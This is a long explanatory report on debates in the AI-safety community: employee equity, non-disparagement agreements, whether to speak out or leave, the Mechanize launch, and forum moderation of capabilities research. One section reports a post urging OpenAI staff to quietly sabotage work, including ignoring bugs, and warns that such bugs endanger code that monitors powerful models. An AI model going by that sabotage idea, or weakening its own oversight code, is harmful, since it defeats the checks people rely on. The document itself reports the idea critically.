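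An Anthropic employee who held equity replied that the equity had almost no effect on their decisions. They could not remember ever thinking about it when they argued internally for something that would cost the company money. They thought their friends, their secure and prestigious job and the pleasure of being in the know were much stronger sources of bias. When somebody pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them, the employee agreed that outsiders had no reason to take their word.

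Carlsmith also conceded that equity, which he would receive only if he stayed long enough, could bias his judgement or simply make the best decision for him different from the best decision for the world. But he was not going to turn down that much money casually. He might donate some of it, and he valued financial security, the freedom to fund his own projects, and being able to help his family and perhaps raise children. He decided to accept the equity for the time being and keep reconsidering.

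He was also unsure what rule would be best for everyone. If only safety staff refused equity, they would earn far less than colleagues who make models more powerful, and some good researchers would choose capabilities work instead. Paying safety staff the same amount in cash would avoid this, but the company would have to agree.

Carlsmith's other precaution was to keep his spending low enough that he could afford to leave or to see his shares lose their value. This keeps him from needing the money, though he may still want it. Some employees have pledged part of their shares to charity, which could eventually fund a good deal of safety work, but they still have a reason to hope the share price rises. One participant saw an advantage in holding equity, because an employee who argues for a costly safety measure may persuade colleagues more easily if they would all lose money from it.

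### Limits on what insiders can say

Carlsmith negotiated his freedom to write before he joined Anthropic. He needs the company's approval to write about his work there, but can otherwise publish what he likes as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also keeps the communications staff informally up to date. The arrangement seems to have worked at least once, in March 2026, when he published his long essay in favour of restraining AI development with a note that he was not speaking for his employer. An established writer with a public following could probably get better terms than a junior engineer, and outsiders can't know how many essays employees decide not to write because they are busy or cautious.

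Some former employees were less free to speak. In mid-2024 Habryka wrote in *Habryka's Shortform Feed* that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which would bar them from ever criticising the company or revealing the agreement. OpenAI had recently been criticised for similar agreements, which it enforced by threatening to withhold equity that people had already earned. Habryka knew of no such threat at Anthropic but thought the effect on public discussion was about as bad.

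Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the company had included standard non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States, and had begun removing them in June. McCandlish said that anyone who had signed could now say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people raising safety concerns. McCandlish regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". Habryka objected that the ones he had seen were perfectly clear. A former employee agreed, saying that their agreement had explicitly forbidden mentioning it and that Anthropic had since released them from it.

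Someone who left in June 2023 had received no such offer, so the practice was not universal. Another commenter said that both clauses were common in start-ups' severance letters, and that an employee who refused would usually lose only a few weeks' or months' pay. Carlsmith thought the secret agreements were bad and that McCandlish's first reply, which McCandlish later clarified, was misleading. The agreements also make the early record harder to interpret, because before mid-2024 a former employee's silence about Anthropic was only weak evidence that the person had no complaints.

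### Staying quiet, speaking out or leaving

To counter both drift and silence, Ishual and Bagiński asked employees who would prefer a ban on AGI to the present race to say so publicly. They also wanted influential employees to press their company to let staff speak without retaliation, and to say publicly if they failed. They asked everyone else to praise people who join a company and speak out, and to be "deeply skeptical of the motives" of those who join and keep quiet. The community would then judge people on whether they were candid about their job rather than whether they took it.

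They gave two main reasons. Governments and companies will find it hard to agree to stop if nobody knows how many of the people building AI would welcome a stop. And unless people who join make a statement that requires some personal sacrifice, outsiders can't tell those who joined to reduce the risk from those who wanted an enjoyable, well-paid job and found a respectable excuse for taking it.

Nanda disagreed, because he did not think a ban was politically feasible and expected public calls for one either to go unnoticed or to annoy people whose cooperation he needed. Senior managers might see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers". He preferred internal memos and discussions. A large company has many groups with different aims, and someone inside can learn which are open to persuasion. Public interviews were especially risky, because companies allow them only for staff they trust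 not to produce embarrassing headlines, and often want the right to edit. Nanda admitted that a listener might therefore draw the wrong conclusions from one of his podcast appearances.

Soares replied that the silence of safety researchers misleads the people who most need to understand the danger. Several elected officials had told him they noticed that the companies talk about risk but never ask anyone to shut them down. He wanted researchers to mention, even in passing, that the situation was crazy and that stopping would be better. In his view, they should leave and say why if a company punished them for that. He thought even a dozen respected people speaking up at one company could make it easier for their colleagues, and eventually their bosses, to say the same.

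A researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind had moved from Nanda's side to Soares's. While at OpenAI, this person had been vaguely afraid to speak publicly, a fear they could not justify afterwards. Even when they hardly cared whether they left, they were scared of doing something that might get them fired. This is only one person's recollection, but it describes a kind of pressure that would not appear in a contract.

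Other people objected to the proposal itself. One commenter predicted that such a norm would pressure people to say more extreme things than they believed. Another said that making respect depend on a public statement was a threat. Several employees still used the thread to support a ban or a pause. One, who did capabilities work at Anthropic, thought a decades-long worldwide moratorium would be a substantial improvement. They stayed because they wanted Anthropic to have more influence, and said they would probably quit if large numbers of people at rival companies felt the same way.

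By 2026, speaking out had clearly become easier for employees, which favoured Soares on that point. The public warnings from Hubinger and Marks suggest this, as does the number of employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier", which Nolan puts at more than 1,300. Ten months earlier, Nanda had said he would be shocked if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, were willing to ask for everyone to be shut down, themselves included. The signatories asked for much less than that, so Nanda may still have been right about the stronger demand.

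Resigning publicly attracts attention, but the attention may not last or accomplish much. Sharma wrote in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he had not expected so many people to share his resignation letter, or to be invited onto podcasts and news programmes. In the letter he warned of a world "in peril" and hinted at tensions inside the company, but Landymore, writing for Futurism, found it "painfully devoid of specifics". People who resign to inform the public need something definite to say, and they give up the access that would let them learn more.

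### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to train models to use computers, later led an internal research infrastructure team, and quit in about August 2026. Zarkesh's letter to former colleagues, published that November, is mostly about how good intentions can lead a company astray. If you believe your company is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead seems altruistic. Compromises on safety then become easier to justify, because falling behind would give a worse company the lead.

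Zarkesh thinks this explains how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first the company was unsure whether to do capabilities research. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. It also dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, as The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) noted.

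The belief in staying ahead also gives people at Anthropic a reason to think badly of their competitors, because racing against OpenAI would be harder to justify if they trusted it more. Zarkesh experienced this personally, and says that becoming less cynical about other companies meant becoming less comfortable with one's own work. Zarkesh had begun to doubt Anthropic's effect on the world before leaving, but recognised the full extent of this motivated reasoning only afterwards.

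Carlsmith's feeling that the world would be worse without Anthropic depends on how he expects its competitors to behave, and the workplace Zarkesh describes would make him expect the worst of them. Zarkesh has since spent three months in hundreds of conversations with employees of other companies, AI safety people and journalists, and may have been swayed by similar pressures there. The letter is more credible because it gives Anthropic considerable credit, including for delaying its next frontier training run, bringing in outside evaluators and publishing useful alignment research. Its larger claims, such as that Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race and hampered international cooperation, are harder to check.

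Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credited Anthropic with a relatively strong but still inadequate safety culture, and thought a company could be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". Someone who expects careful engineering to be enough has a good reason to join the most careful company. If the problem is much harder, that company's main contribution may be to help everyone slow down.

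EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports Zarkesh's argument that Anthropic's example would have little effect on rivals without trust and cooperation. An agreement to slow down would need the same trust, since any measure of progress leaves room for judgement and helps some companies more than others. OpenAI recently published figures showing how well its models predict text, which companies normally guard closely. Zarkesh saw this as a conciliatory gesture, but allowed that OpenAI might also expect to benefit from limits based on those figures. There will be reasonable objections to every such proposal, and Anthropic may struggle to separate them from its wish to stay ahead. If Zarkesh is right, many of the people involved in that decision will have joined Anthropic because they did not trust its rivals.

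## Public criticism of people who join or start AI companies

Someone who joins an AI company to make it safer may have friends who think that doing so helps to end the world, and some of those friends say so in public. This open moral criticism, or censure, is a sanction that anyone with a forum or X account can impose, even without control over money or jobs.

Censure, such as calling the founder of a new AI company a traitor, goes further than disagreement. A person can predict that the company will speed up AI without thinking less of its founder.

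### Whom critics blame, and for what

The people who are criticized have different amounts of control over what their companies do. A chief executive can change how a company lobbies, but an engineer can only argue against the lobbying or leave. Founders have the most freedom before they start a company, because nobody depends on it yet. *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working* has an unusually long list of targets, which includes everyone who leads, works in, funds or lobbies for the AI industry, and people who defend it on social media.

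Critics also have different grounds, and each calls for a different defence.

| Ground | Accusation | What would rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | The work brings dangerous AI sooner | Evidence that it has little effect, or that delay would not help |
| Broken promises | A company or its leaders said one thing and did another | Evidence that they never promised it, or that they kept their word |
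| Misused trust | Someone turned money, information or standing against the purpose for which they received it | Evidence that it came with no such purpose, or that they did not use it |

Some complaints are about honesty more generally. Habryka accused Anthropic of secret non-disparagement agreements, a charge that would have been just as serious against a company in any other industry. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* criticises the company's leaders for playing down their ties to effective altruism. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, had called the term a bit outdated and said she did not identify with it. Her husband, Karnofsky, had co-founded one of the movement's best-known funders and joined Anthropic in January 2025.

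### The launch of Mechanize

On 17 April 2025, Tamay Besiroglu announced on X that he was starting Mechanize, a company that would work towards "the full automation of all work" (Firstpost, *US researcher launches startup to replace all working humans with AI bots*, 2025). He and his co-founders, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, all came from Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, which Besiroglu had co-founded in 2022. Barnett had already left Epoch, while the other two planned to stay for "another month or so" (Dyos, *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup*, 2025).

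Mechanize planned to build tests, training data and simulated workplaces where AI models could practise office tasks. Its founders said current models were unreliable, struggled with long tasks and could not carry out long-term plans, and that their product would help fix these weaknesses. They put the possible market at the world's entire wage bill, about $60 trillion a year. This is clearly capabilities work, because the founders described the weaknesses they wanted to fix as the main obstacles to automating the economy.

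Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, replied to Besiroglu on X: "You are a traitor." Dyos also quotes a sadder reply, which began "Alas" and called the news "approximate confirmation" that Epoch's research was feeding directly into work on frontier capabilities. Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* attributes that reply to Habryka. The launch revived a suspicion about Epoch, because critics had already complained that it had not been open enough about its connection with OpenAI.

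Epoch's account on X had shared the announcement and wished the founders luck, which some people took as an endorsement. But one of Epoch's directors complained in a post, "Yay just what I wanted for my bday: a comms crisis" (quoted in TechCrunch, *Famed AI researcher launches controversial startup to replace all human workers everywhere*, 2025).

One EA Forum user tried persuasion instead, asking Mechanize's founders to explain in detail why they thought the project was beneficial and low in risk, and proposing a public debate. The user feared a repeat of Anthropic, with people from the community starting a company that ended up advancing capabilities, and asked readers not to attack the founders personally. An Anthropic employee replied that the cases were not very similar, because Anthropic's founders had set out to make AI go well, whereas Mechanize mostly made no altruistic claims. The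 employee also doubted that a debate would help, since Mechanize's founders had been arguing about AI risk for years and had presumably heard the objections.

### Barnett's answer

Barnett wrote on the EA Forum that a prominent effective altruist had called him a "sellout and traitor" simply because he had co-founded an AI start-up. This was probably Elmore, since a forum user who defended the accusation attributed it to "Holly". However, the message Dyos quotes was addressed to Besiroglu. Barnett thought that slowing AI down had become a "sacred" value for much of the community, even though the case for it rested on questionable assumptions. In his view, faster progress would bring large medical and economic benefits to people alive today, and would not predictably cause enough long-term harm to outweigh them.

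This defence addressed the charge of accelerating AI, but one critic had a different objection. The critic said that Barnett had accepted money for AI safety work and was now allegedly using the results to start a company that did the opposite of what the funders wanted. If so, the critic argued, this was a betrayal whether or not speeding up AI was good.

Barnett then denied misusing anyone's trust:

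- He had never taken money meant for slowing AI down and spent it on speeding AI up.
- Mechanize was a new company with its own funding, and received none of the charitable money that had supported his earlier work.
- It did not plan to make meaningful use of benchmarks, datasets or tools from his previous jobs.
- As far as he knew, the grant that had paid for his work at Epoch said nothing about slowing AI.
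- Even if it had, an employee does not owe lifelong loyalty to the opinions of a former employer's donors.

The critic corrected the original comment after another user, Chris Leong, pointed out that the funders had probably wanted to understand trends in AI rather than slow it down. The critic also moved some of the blame from Barnett to Epoch's founders, particularly Besiroglu, for either misrepresenting the organisation or hiring the wrong people.

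Nobody in the exchange produced evidence that Mechanize was using Epoch's data or tools. But the founders could hardly avoid using what they had learned at Epoch, because someone who has spent years studying which skills AI models lack knows which skills to sell training for. In a parallel discussion on LessWrong, one commenter noted that companies resort to patents and non-compete agreements because people take such knowledge with them when they change jobs.

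### Whether they owed the community anything

Barnett was right that a lifelong duty would be absurd, but one of his critics thought a temporary duty was normal. The critic imagined a lawyer who spends several years gaining skills and a reputation at an environmental charity, then goes straight to a lucrative job with a timber company. Many people would call that lawyer a sellout, even if the contract with the charity allowed the move. Governments often restrict what officials can do right after they leave office, partly because even the appearance of cashing in on public service damages trust. The critic would still "probably acquit" Barnett, but did not want people to conclude that no such duty exists.

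Leong argued that an organisation that forecasts AI progress needs staff who disagree about the danger, because they can correct one another's biases, and outsiders who share information with it freely. In Leong's view, if the least worried staff leave to make money by speeding AI up, other organisations will be more reluctant to hire such people, outsiders will share less, and funders will find it harder to support this kind of research. Leong called this "burning of the commons" and was willing to describe the launch as "a betrayal of sorts", but avoided the word "traitor" because it turns one action into a permanent trait.

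Barnett thought this was much too charitable to the person who had insulted him. He had denied a specific accusation made without evidence, yet people kept asking questions as though it might be true. He compared this to the behaviour of a cult. Leong replied that "meaningful use" was vague enough to need explaining, and that the community had learned from OpenAI and Bankman-Fried not to take such assurances at face value. Barnett later admitted that the cult comparison had "generated more heat than light".

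The argument was also about what Epoch had led people to expect. It had raised money on the EA Forum in early 2023, to last until September 2025, and was still advertising jobs there in December 2024. A commenter asked whether donors would have funded it for so long if they had known how its views would change, and whether a charity in that position should offer to return unspent money. Other users said Epoch had never been a safety organisation and people had assumed it shared their concerns. The founders of Mechanize had not hidden their opinions. One user who had listened to several hours of podcasts with them said that by the end of one episode they were almost openly laughing at the traditional arguments about AI risk.

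Because people can't easily betray a cause they have publicly rejected, that candour is a good defence against the charge of misused trust, but not against the charge of accelerating AI. One forum user suggested three explanations for why someone starts a harmful company: they know it does harm and want the money, they have convinced themselves it is harmless, or they have made an honest mistake. The user thought the founders' long record of scepticism made an honest mistake more likely. If so, people who fear AI have just as much reason to oppose Mechanize, but less reason to call its founders traitors.

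### How the criticism spread to Epoch's director

Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director and another of its founders, was criticised for saying that he supported faster AI development, though he was not joining Mechanize. He had started Epoch to get better evidence about AI, and had become more sceptical of the danger as he learned more. He said that his staff held a range of views and that he tried to make Epoch's work useful to people who disagreed with him.

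Sevilla upset people most with a post on X in which he said that he "selfishly" cared about his family and friends benefiting from AI, and that for some of his older relatives it might matter a great deal whether AI transformed the economy in 10 years or in 20. He said he would not accept a 100-year delay to reduce the chance of AI being bad for the world from 15 per cent to 1 per cent, though he would seriously consider it if the chance fell a hundredfold.

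This is less callous than it sounds, because the delay in Sevilla's example removes only 0.14 percentage points of risk a year. Carlsmith estimates that a year of delay must remove between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to be worthwhile, depending on how much weight future people get. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would also turn the offer down.

EA Forum users argued at length about whether Sevilla was allowed to feel this way. Effective altruists aim to give everyone's interests equal weight, and one critic compared him to a politician, who should not favour their own mother when voting on a law. Another user replied that if Epoch sped up AI and this helped Sevilla's relatives, it would help everyone else's relatives too, so he was choosing between people alive now and people in the future. This user also suspected that many people who want to slow AI down are thinking of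 their own children and are not criticised for it. The user thought Sevilla had misjudged the risks but had not broken any rule of the community.

### Mechanize's investors

Not all effective altruists disapproved of Mechanize. Arab Times lists Patrick Collison, Jeff Dean and Marcus Abramovitch among the company's backers. Abramovitch, who manages a cryptocurrency fund and describes himself as an effective altruist, said the team "have thought deeper on AI than anyone I know".

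The investment came up again a year later, when *Manifund's Falcon Fund* (Abramovitch and Austin, 2026) announced a new animal welfare fund that Abramovitch would lead. To show that he could spot talent, it listed his early investment in Mechanize alongside his grants to AI safety researchers. Michael Dickens objected that Mechanize did not belong in a record of AI safety work, because it was trying to replace human labour and its founders denied that misaligned AI was a concern.

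Abramovitch replied that he would have left it out. He had invested because he expected to make money, and he had. Mechanize had no trouble finding investors, so his money had only replaced someone else's. In the previous five months he had given about $450,000 to animal welfare, and without this investment he would have given less. This is the replaceability argument again, and it is more convincing for money than for skilled work. One investor's dollar buys the same computers as another's, whereas a second-choice engineer may be noticeably worse. But a popular start-up's first investors also lend it their reputation, and Abramovitch had praised the team in the press.

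Austin Chen, the other author, had insisted on including the investment and defended it. Chen thought most businesses do good and considered Mechanize good or at least neutral. The company mostly sold programming environments to Anthropic, whose progress Chen was inclined to welcome. Chen called the idea that the founders had betrayed Epoch or its funders "quite fake".

In April 2025, one forum user wondered why people were so worried about Mechanize, since start-ups with wild ambitions nearly always fail. A year later, its main customer was a frontier AI company. Public criticism had not stopped Mechanize from raising money and finding customers, or one of its first investors from asking effective altruists for $2 million. The most popular comment on his post praised him for giving away more than 60 per cent of his lifetime earnings.

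### Samin's advice to Anthropic employees

Many people at Anthropic, unlike the Mechanize founders, claim to be making AI safer. In 2025 Mikhail Samin, a frequent critic of the company, appealed to them on LessWrong. Samin said dozens of people did capabilities work at Anthropic because they thought having Anthropic at the frontier was good for the world, though they would refuse the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Samin thought they were wrong, and that Anthropic's part in the race made it more likely that AI would kill everyone, and that it would happen sooner.

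Samin advised against work that advances capabilities, but not against all work at Anthropic. "Work on alignment at Anthropic if you must," Samin wrote, claiming no strong opinion on that. Samin also told employees to stop deferring to Dario Amodei on politics and to ask whether the company's actions made sense given what they believed it was trying to achieve. Unlike the charge of treason, this advice gave its targets something they could do, since a capabilities researcher who agreed could ask to move to a safety team the next day.

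Samin's main evidence was that Anthropic had lobbied against laws that would force companies to have responsible scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company must have in place before it builds more capable models. Anthropic had also given only lukewarm support to SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024. Part of this evidence came from a private meeting, which Samin would not describe in detail because doing so would reveal the source. An employee of an AI company replied that Samin had not distinguished laws that require every company to have such a policy from laws that specify its contents in detail. The employee supported the first kind but thought it would have been a serious mistake to write the ideas of 2023 into law.

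Another commenter, defending Anthropic, estimated that the world was spending $200 billion on capabilities and only $0.1 billion on alignment. A company that raised these figures to $210 billion and $1 billion would increase capabilities spending by 5 per cent and alignment spending tenfold. The commenter thought it very unlikely that humanity would survive with the first set of figures but not with the second. The weak point of this argument is its assumption that more spending on alignment research produces useful progress. Samin's supporters in the thread thought alignment was so much harder than capabilities that the extra alignment money would achieve little. One of them put most of their remaining hope in something stopping AI research altogether, in which case the extra $10 billion spent on capabilities matters more.

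In a later exchange, one participant argued that anyone who devotes their working life to a company has a strong duty to check whether it is doing serious harm, and to object if its leaders lobby against regulation. This participant stressed that not every Anthropic employee was bad and that some of the research might be very helpful. A researcher on the other side thought it was probably good that Anthropic had pushed the frontier. The researcher also thought it was sometimes good that Anthropic's leaders had not felt more pressure from their staff, because people in AI safety often have strong but rather arbitrary ideas about what would be terrible. Yet the same researcher believed that the leaders had been either dishonest or negligently bad at predicting their own behaviour when they talked about whether they would push the frontier.

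Samin followed this with a much longer post collecting examples of Anthropic's leaders apparently misleading people, hoping to reduce trust in them somewhat. One reader agreed that someone should collect such evidence, but thought Samin was trying more to lower trust than to work out what had happened. For instance, the post did not discuss how often a company's leaders have to change their minds for good reasons. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, Greenblatt guesses that people on LessWrong are too pessimistic about the decisions Anthropic's leaders will make and that Anthropic's employees are too optimistic, though he is less sure about LessWrong. He also doubts that ordinary employees can much influence the company's most important decisions by pressuring its leaders. If so, appeals to employees work mainly by changing what the employees themselves do.

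### "Stop doing good work"

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to put its models on a classified Pentagon network, hours after the US government blacklisted Anthropic. Nick (2026) posted the news on the EA Forum the next day in *OpenAI from Non-profit to deal with the U.S. Department of War*, and a reader pointed out that 80,000 Hours had once ranked weapons research sixth among the most harmful jobs. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reports that a small crowd chanted against robot wars and mass surveillance outside OpenAI's headquarters the following Tuesday, while people who seemed to be employees walked past avoiding eye contact.

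Around the same time, the LessWrong post *OpenAI employees* noted that many people said OpenAI's staff were morally obliged to quit. It went further, proposing that they stay and stop doing good work. They could overlook bugs, approve AI-written code without reading it and spend their time on office politics. The post argued that cancelled subscriptions would hardly hurt OpenAI, because most of its money came from investors hoping to replace human workers. It also argued that only the staff could make OpenAI change course, and that they could easily find another job if they were fired.

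Most replies were hostile, and many came from people who disliked OpenAI at least as much as the author did. One commenter had protested outside its offices because they believed it was risking human extinction. This commenter thought that every contract contains an unwritten promise not to use it to harm the other side, and that an employee who no longer believes in the company should "just do the decent thing and quit". Another believed that a sane civilisation would jail AI developers, but still objected to describing secret bad work as good behaviour. The objection was partly practical, because a person who turns on one employer after deciding it is evil gives every future colleague a reason to wonder whether they will be next.

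Some people defended the author. One argued that employees agree to do certain work for pay, not to serve the chief executive's goals. The author added that OpenAI had started as a charity meant to benefit humanity, so its leaders had broken the understanding first. A critic granted the point but thought that a post proposing sabotage should have included it. Someone else suggested distinguishing working to rule, which requires no lies, from sabotage such as hiding a flaw in the company's code. Most of the author's suggestions were closer to working to rule, although pretending not to have seen a bug involves lying.

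Dishonesty aside, there is reason to doubt that the plan would make anyone safer. If only some of the staff slack off, the company may work nearly as fast but with more mistakes in its systems. If it does slow down, a rival may overtake it. Overlooked bugs are especially dangerous in the code that monitors or restrains a powerful model.

The post also wrongly said that Altman had no children, when he had had a son the year before. In the comments on *OpenAI employees*, its author stood by the main point but admitted to having written it quickly, and asked whether to take it down and try again. One reply suggested that "quit Open AI" was a more honest appeal. The community seems to care less about the rule against capabilities work than about the rule against deceiving people, even when the deception targets an employer that many members regard as a threat to humanity.

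### What criticism does to the conversation

Replying to a post by Greenblatt, an Anthropic employee gave reasons for taking part in LessWrong discussions less often. The biggest was being busy, but other users' behaviour also discouraged the employee. The employee would join a discussion because of an interesting technical point, then find that people were no longer curious about it and were using the conversation to get Anthropic to change its behaviour. Some assumed that the employee shared whatever they took to be the company's official opinion. Others were rude, or read each sentence for clues about Anthropic's plans.

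This made writing slow, because the employee had to guess which remarks somebody might misunderstand and which ones a hostile reader might quote out of context. The employee particularly feared saying that Anthropic should do something and having readers take it as a promise that it would.

The employee thought it was right to apply social pressure to AI developers if you believe they are doing harm, but asked critics to keep that pressure out of scientific discussions as far as possible, and perhaps on X. The employee agreed with Greenblatt's post that criticism of the companies should become less rude but not necessarily less hostile. "Anthropic's plan would probably fail, and you should not be helping with it" is hostile, but a person can answer it, unlike an insult. Critics could also argue about the technical point for longer before moving on to what Anthropic ought to do, and say openly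 when they were moving on.

One critic agreed that these changes would help a little but thought the simplest remedy was for Anthropic's leaders to choose a place to answer general criticism and respond there reliably. Amodei could take comments on his blog, for example, or the leadership could answer questions on LessWrong every three months. Other people could then direct off-topic complaints there, and the critic would gladly help keep other discussions on topic. Until then, the critic expected people with nowhere else to raise general criticism to keep bringing it up with whichever employees were available.

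That is probably true, but it means that a researcher who comes to discuss an experiment gets criticized in place of a chief executive who stays away. It also leaves the critics less informed, because employees who talk openly about technical work are among the few people who can tell outsiders what the companies are getting wrong. The employees who find LessWrong most unpleasant will have left without writing about it.

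### Alexander's warning about shaming

Alexander predicted a larger harm in 2022, when he warned that a campaign to shame AI companies would most damage those most susceptible to it, by which he meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down because their leaders had a change of heart or their employees grumbled and quit, the lead would pass to companies just behind them that cared less about safety, such as Facebook and Salesforce. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to build it in 2044. He had made up the dates, and admitted that a much longer delay might change the answer.

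Four years later the companies he wanted to protect are still ahead, even though some of their employees have quit. *OpenAI Exodus* lists safety-minded people who left OpenAI in 2024, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He gave up shares worth 85 per cent of his family's wealth rather than sign a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI may have become less careful because it lost some of its most cautious staff, but it kept building more powerful models and did not lose its lead to Facebook.

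The prediction has not been fully tested, because the community never ran the campaign that Alexander described. Its criticism over four years was mild, consisting of scattered posts, a few insults and some small protests, and many of its members kept working at the companies and defending them.

The companies have sometimes given way on specific complaints. After the outcry over its exit agreements, OpenAI confirmed that it would not cancel shares that former employees had already earned. Anthropic released former employees from their secrecy clauses. Neither concession was a large one, and neither slowed down the development of AI. Alexander's argument hardly applies to criticism of this kind, because it has a clear remedy that a company can adopt without falling behind. The same might be true of calls for more safety research. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that all the leading companies spend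 far too little on it even from a selfish point of view. If he is right, a company that gave in to pressure to spend more would not necessarily lose ground.

Alexander was more convincing about whom the criticism hurts. Mechanize's founders did not share the community's fears or need its money, so its disapproval did them little harm beyond some unpleasant weeks online. Sevilla and his colleagues at Epoch, who stayed at a research non-profit and hoped that people worried about AI would keep using its work, had to deal with the crisis. Likewise, rude comments on LessWrong burden Anthropic employees who still read them, but not engineers at rival companies who have never heard of the site.

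The same reasoning implies that public criticism will have less effect as the companies become less connected to their critics. When Alexander wrote, Anthropic's leaders had reason to care what rationalists and effective altruists thought of them, because members of both groups had helped fund the company. By 2025 its president was telling journalists that she did not describe herself as an effective altruist. But many of the staff still have friends in the community, and their friends' disapproval may still influence where they work, even if it no longer has much influence on what the company does.

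## Moderation and social pressure over capabilities posts on forums

A researcher who would never work for an AI company can still help one by posting a good idea on LessWrong, where the company's engineers can read it. To stop such a post from spreading, a moderator can remove it, readers can downvote it, or someone can privately ask the author to take it down. Authors who expect any of this may decide not to post, and there is no record of that decision unless they write about it later.

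### What moderators remove

LessWrong welcomes posts on practically any topic. Its moderators remove obvious spam and criminal activity and, "to a very limited degree", material that seriously threatens the site's long-term values, mission and culture. When a user asked about this last category, a moderator said the team would treat such a removal as a very big deal and expected to consider one extremely rarely. In most cases the team would rather unlist a post, so that people need a link to find it.

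Ben Pace, one of LessWrong's administrators, came closest to setting out a policy on dangerous information. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, a user asked him to delete a post criticising the US Centers for Disease Control because they considered it an infohazard. Pace (2020) explained why he disagreed in *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong’s Infohazard Policies*. If someone posted their best guess at how to build a pathogen that could kill at least 1 per cent of humanity, he would move the post back to the author's drafts and talk to them. He would keep it off the site if they seemed indifferent to the harm, partly because LessWrong ranks high in search results. Pace named AI capabilities as another area of concern but did not say when he would remove a post about them. He had thought about redesigning the site so that people could discuss and vet such ideas privately.

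In its guide to norms, the EA Forum asks users to be kind, honest and relevant, and describes its moderation as "pretty light". Its rules about AI concern who wrote a post: bots must identify themselves, and people must disclose when AI wrote more than 10 per cent of the text.

There is no known written rule against posts that could advance capabilities on any of the three forums, and no known case of a moderator removing such a post, though LessWrong's public log of deletions and bans may contain one. The Alignment Forum can also refuse to let someone post. People who wanted a rule kept asking for one, which suggests that they did not know of any. LessWrong's *Information Hazards* page lists a September 2020 appeal by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy for an AI infohazard policy. When the AI safety company Conjecture published its internal policy, it remarked that very few posts had tried to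 turn the discussion into something people could follow. One commenter suspected that the community's commitment to seeking the truth made it reluctant to censor anything.

Moderators can also decline to promote a post. LessWrong's moderators decide which posts qualify for the front page, and they choose about three posts a week to send to a mailing list that had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. If they passed over a post because it might help AI companies, nobody outside the team would know.

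### The downvoting dispute

LessWrong ranks recent posts by their votes and age, so an unpopular post soon drops far down the list. Voters do not have to give a reason. The EA Forum's guide calls explaining a downvote optional but helpful.

In July 2023 a hobbyist asked LessWrong readers whether it would be dangerous to publish a program that tests how well language models reason about cause and effect. The next day the hobbyist complained, in *Commentless downvoting is not a good way to fight infohazards*, that people had downvoted the question without answering it. Such an author can't tell whether readers think the project is dangerous, boring or badly explained. The hobbyist argued that people who believe they can recognise infohazards have a duty to help authors recognise them too, and asked safety researchers to offer private evaluations or at least publish guidelines. The hobbyist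 also warned that if readers downvoted this post without good reasons, they would stop consulting LessWrong and decide alone what to publish.

The evidence for the complaint was thin. One reader pointed out that the question had gone up only hours earlier, on a weekend, and had 10 points from five votes. Another had skimmed it and had nothing to say. But the hobbyist was right about the incentive, because a cautious author who asks for advice first may get downvoted and receive no advice, while a careless one who never asks avoids this kind of downvote.

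One reader did answer the original question, saying that the hobbyist should ideally show the work to a large but closed group of researchers who understood the risks. Without such a group, the reader thought publishing was plausibly better than abandoning the project, and suggested adding a disclaimer asking people not to use the work to advance capabilities.

### Requests to authors and moderators

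In the best-documented private request, Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture asked Oliver Habryka to delete a few of the critical comments on a post about OpenAI by Jacob Hilton, who then worked there. Alfour considered those comments insulting. One commenter had parodied the post by replacing OpenAI with the cigarette maker Philip Morris. Habryka and Alfour discussed the request publicly more than a year later. Habryka compared deleting criticism to asking a journal to skip peer review, and thought that making some truths taboo damages a group's thinking about everything else. Hilton had not wanted the comments removed either. Alfour complained that the site's rules seemed ad hoc, and Habryka acknowledged that the team had written a lot about moderation but had not collected it in one place.

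With moderators this reluctant, someone who wants to suppress a capabilities idea usually has to persuade the people who know it. In late 2023 a LessWrong user proposed that people should keep quiet about anything a colleague tells them and considers dangerous to spread, unless they already knew it or later discover it themselves. People could then share such ideas with colleagues without making a leak more likely. A commenter agreed that one should respect requests for secrecy, but did not want to defer to everyone's fears, because some people think "everything under the sun" is dangerous.

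niplav, in *niplav's Shortform*, outlined a more formal system for reducing the spread of infohazards. The proposal concluded that its disadvantages probably outweighed its advantages in biosecurity, but that the reverse was true for research on AI capabilities.

### Leake's plea

In *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, Tamsin Leake (2024), co-founder of the alignment research organisation Orthogonal, asked nearly everyone to stop posting about AI. Leake argued that almost any insight about AI helps capabilities more than alignment, because far more people work on capabilities, with far more money, and their problem is easier. Alignment researchers may also be better at working things out for themselves, so a published idea is more likely to tell a capabilities researcher something new. Leake therefore asked authors to consider whether a post helps alignment more than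 capabilities, not just whether it helps alignment.

Leake answered the obvious objections by arguing that drawing attention to an already public idea can make it do more damage, and that even a small harm counts. Silence would slow alignment research too, but Leake preferred that to the existing flow of papers and posts. Leake knew of nowhere researchers could share ideas privately, so advised them to keep their ideas to themselves, or to stop thinking about AI and take up a video game if they found that too difficult.

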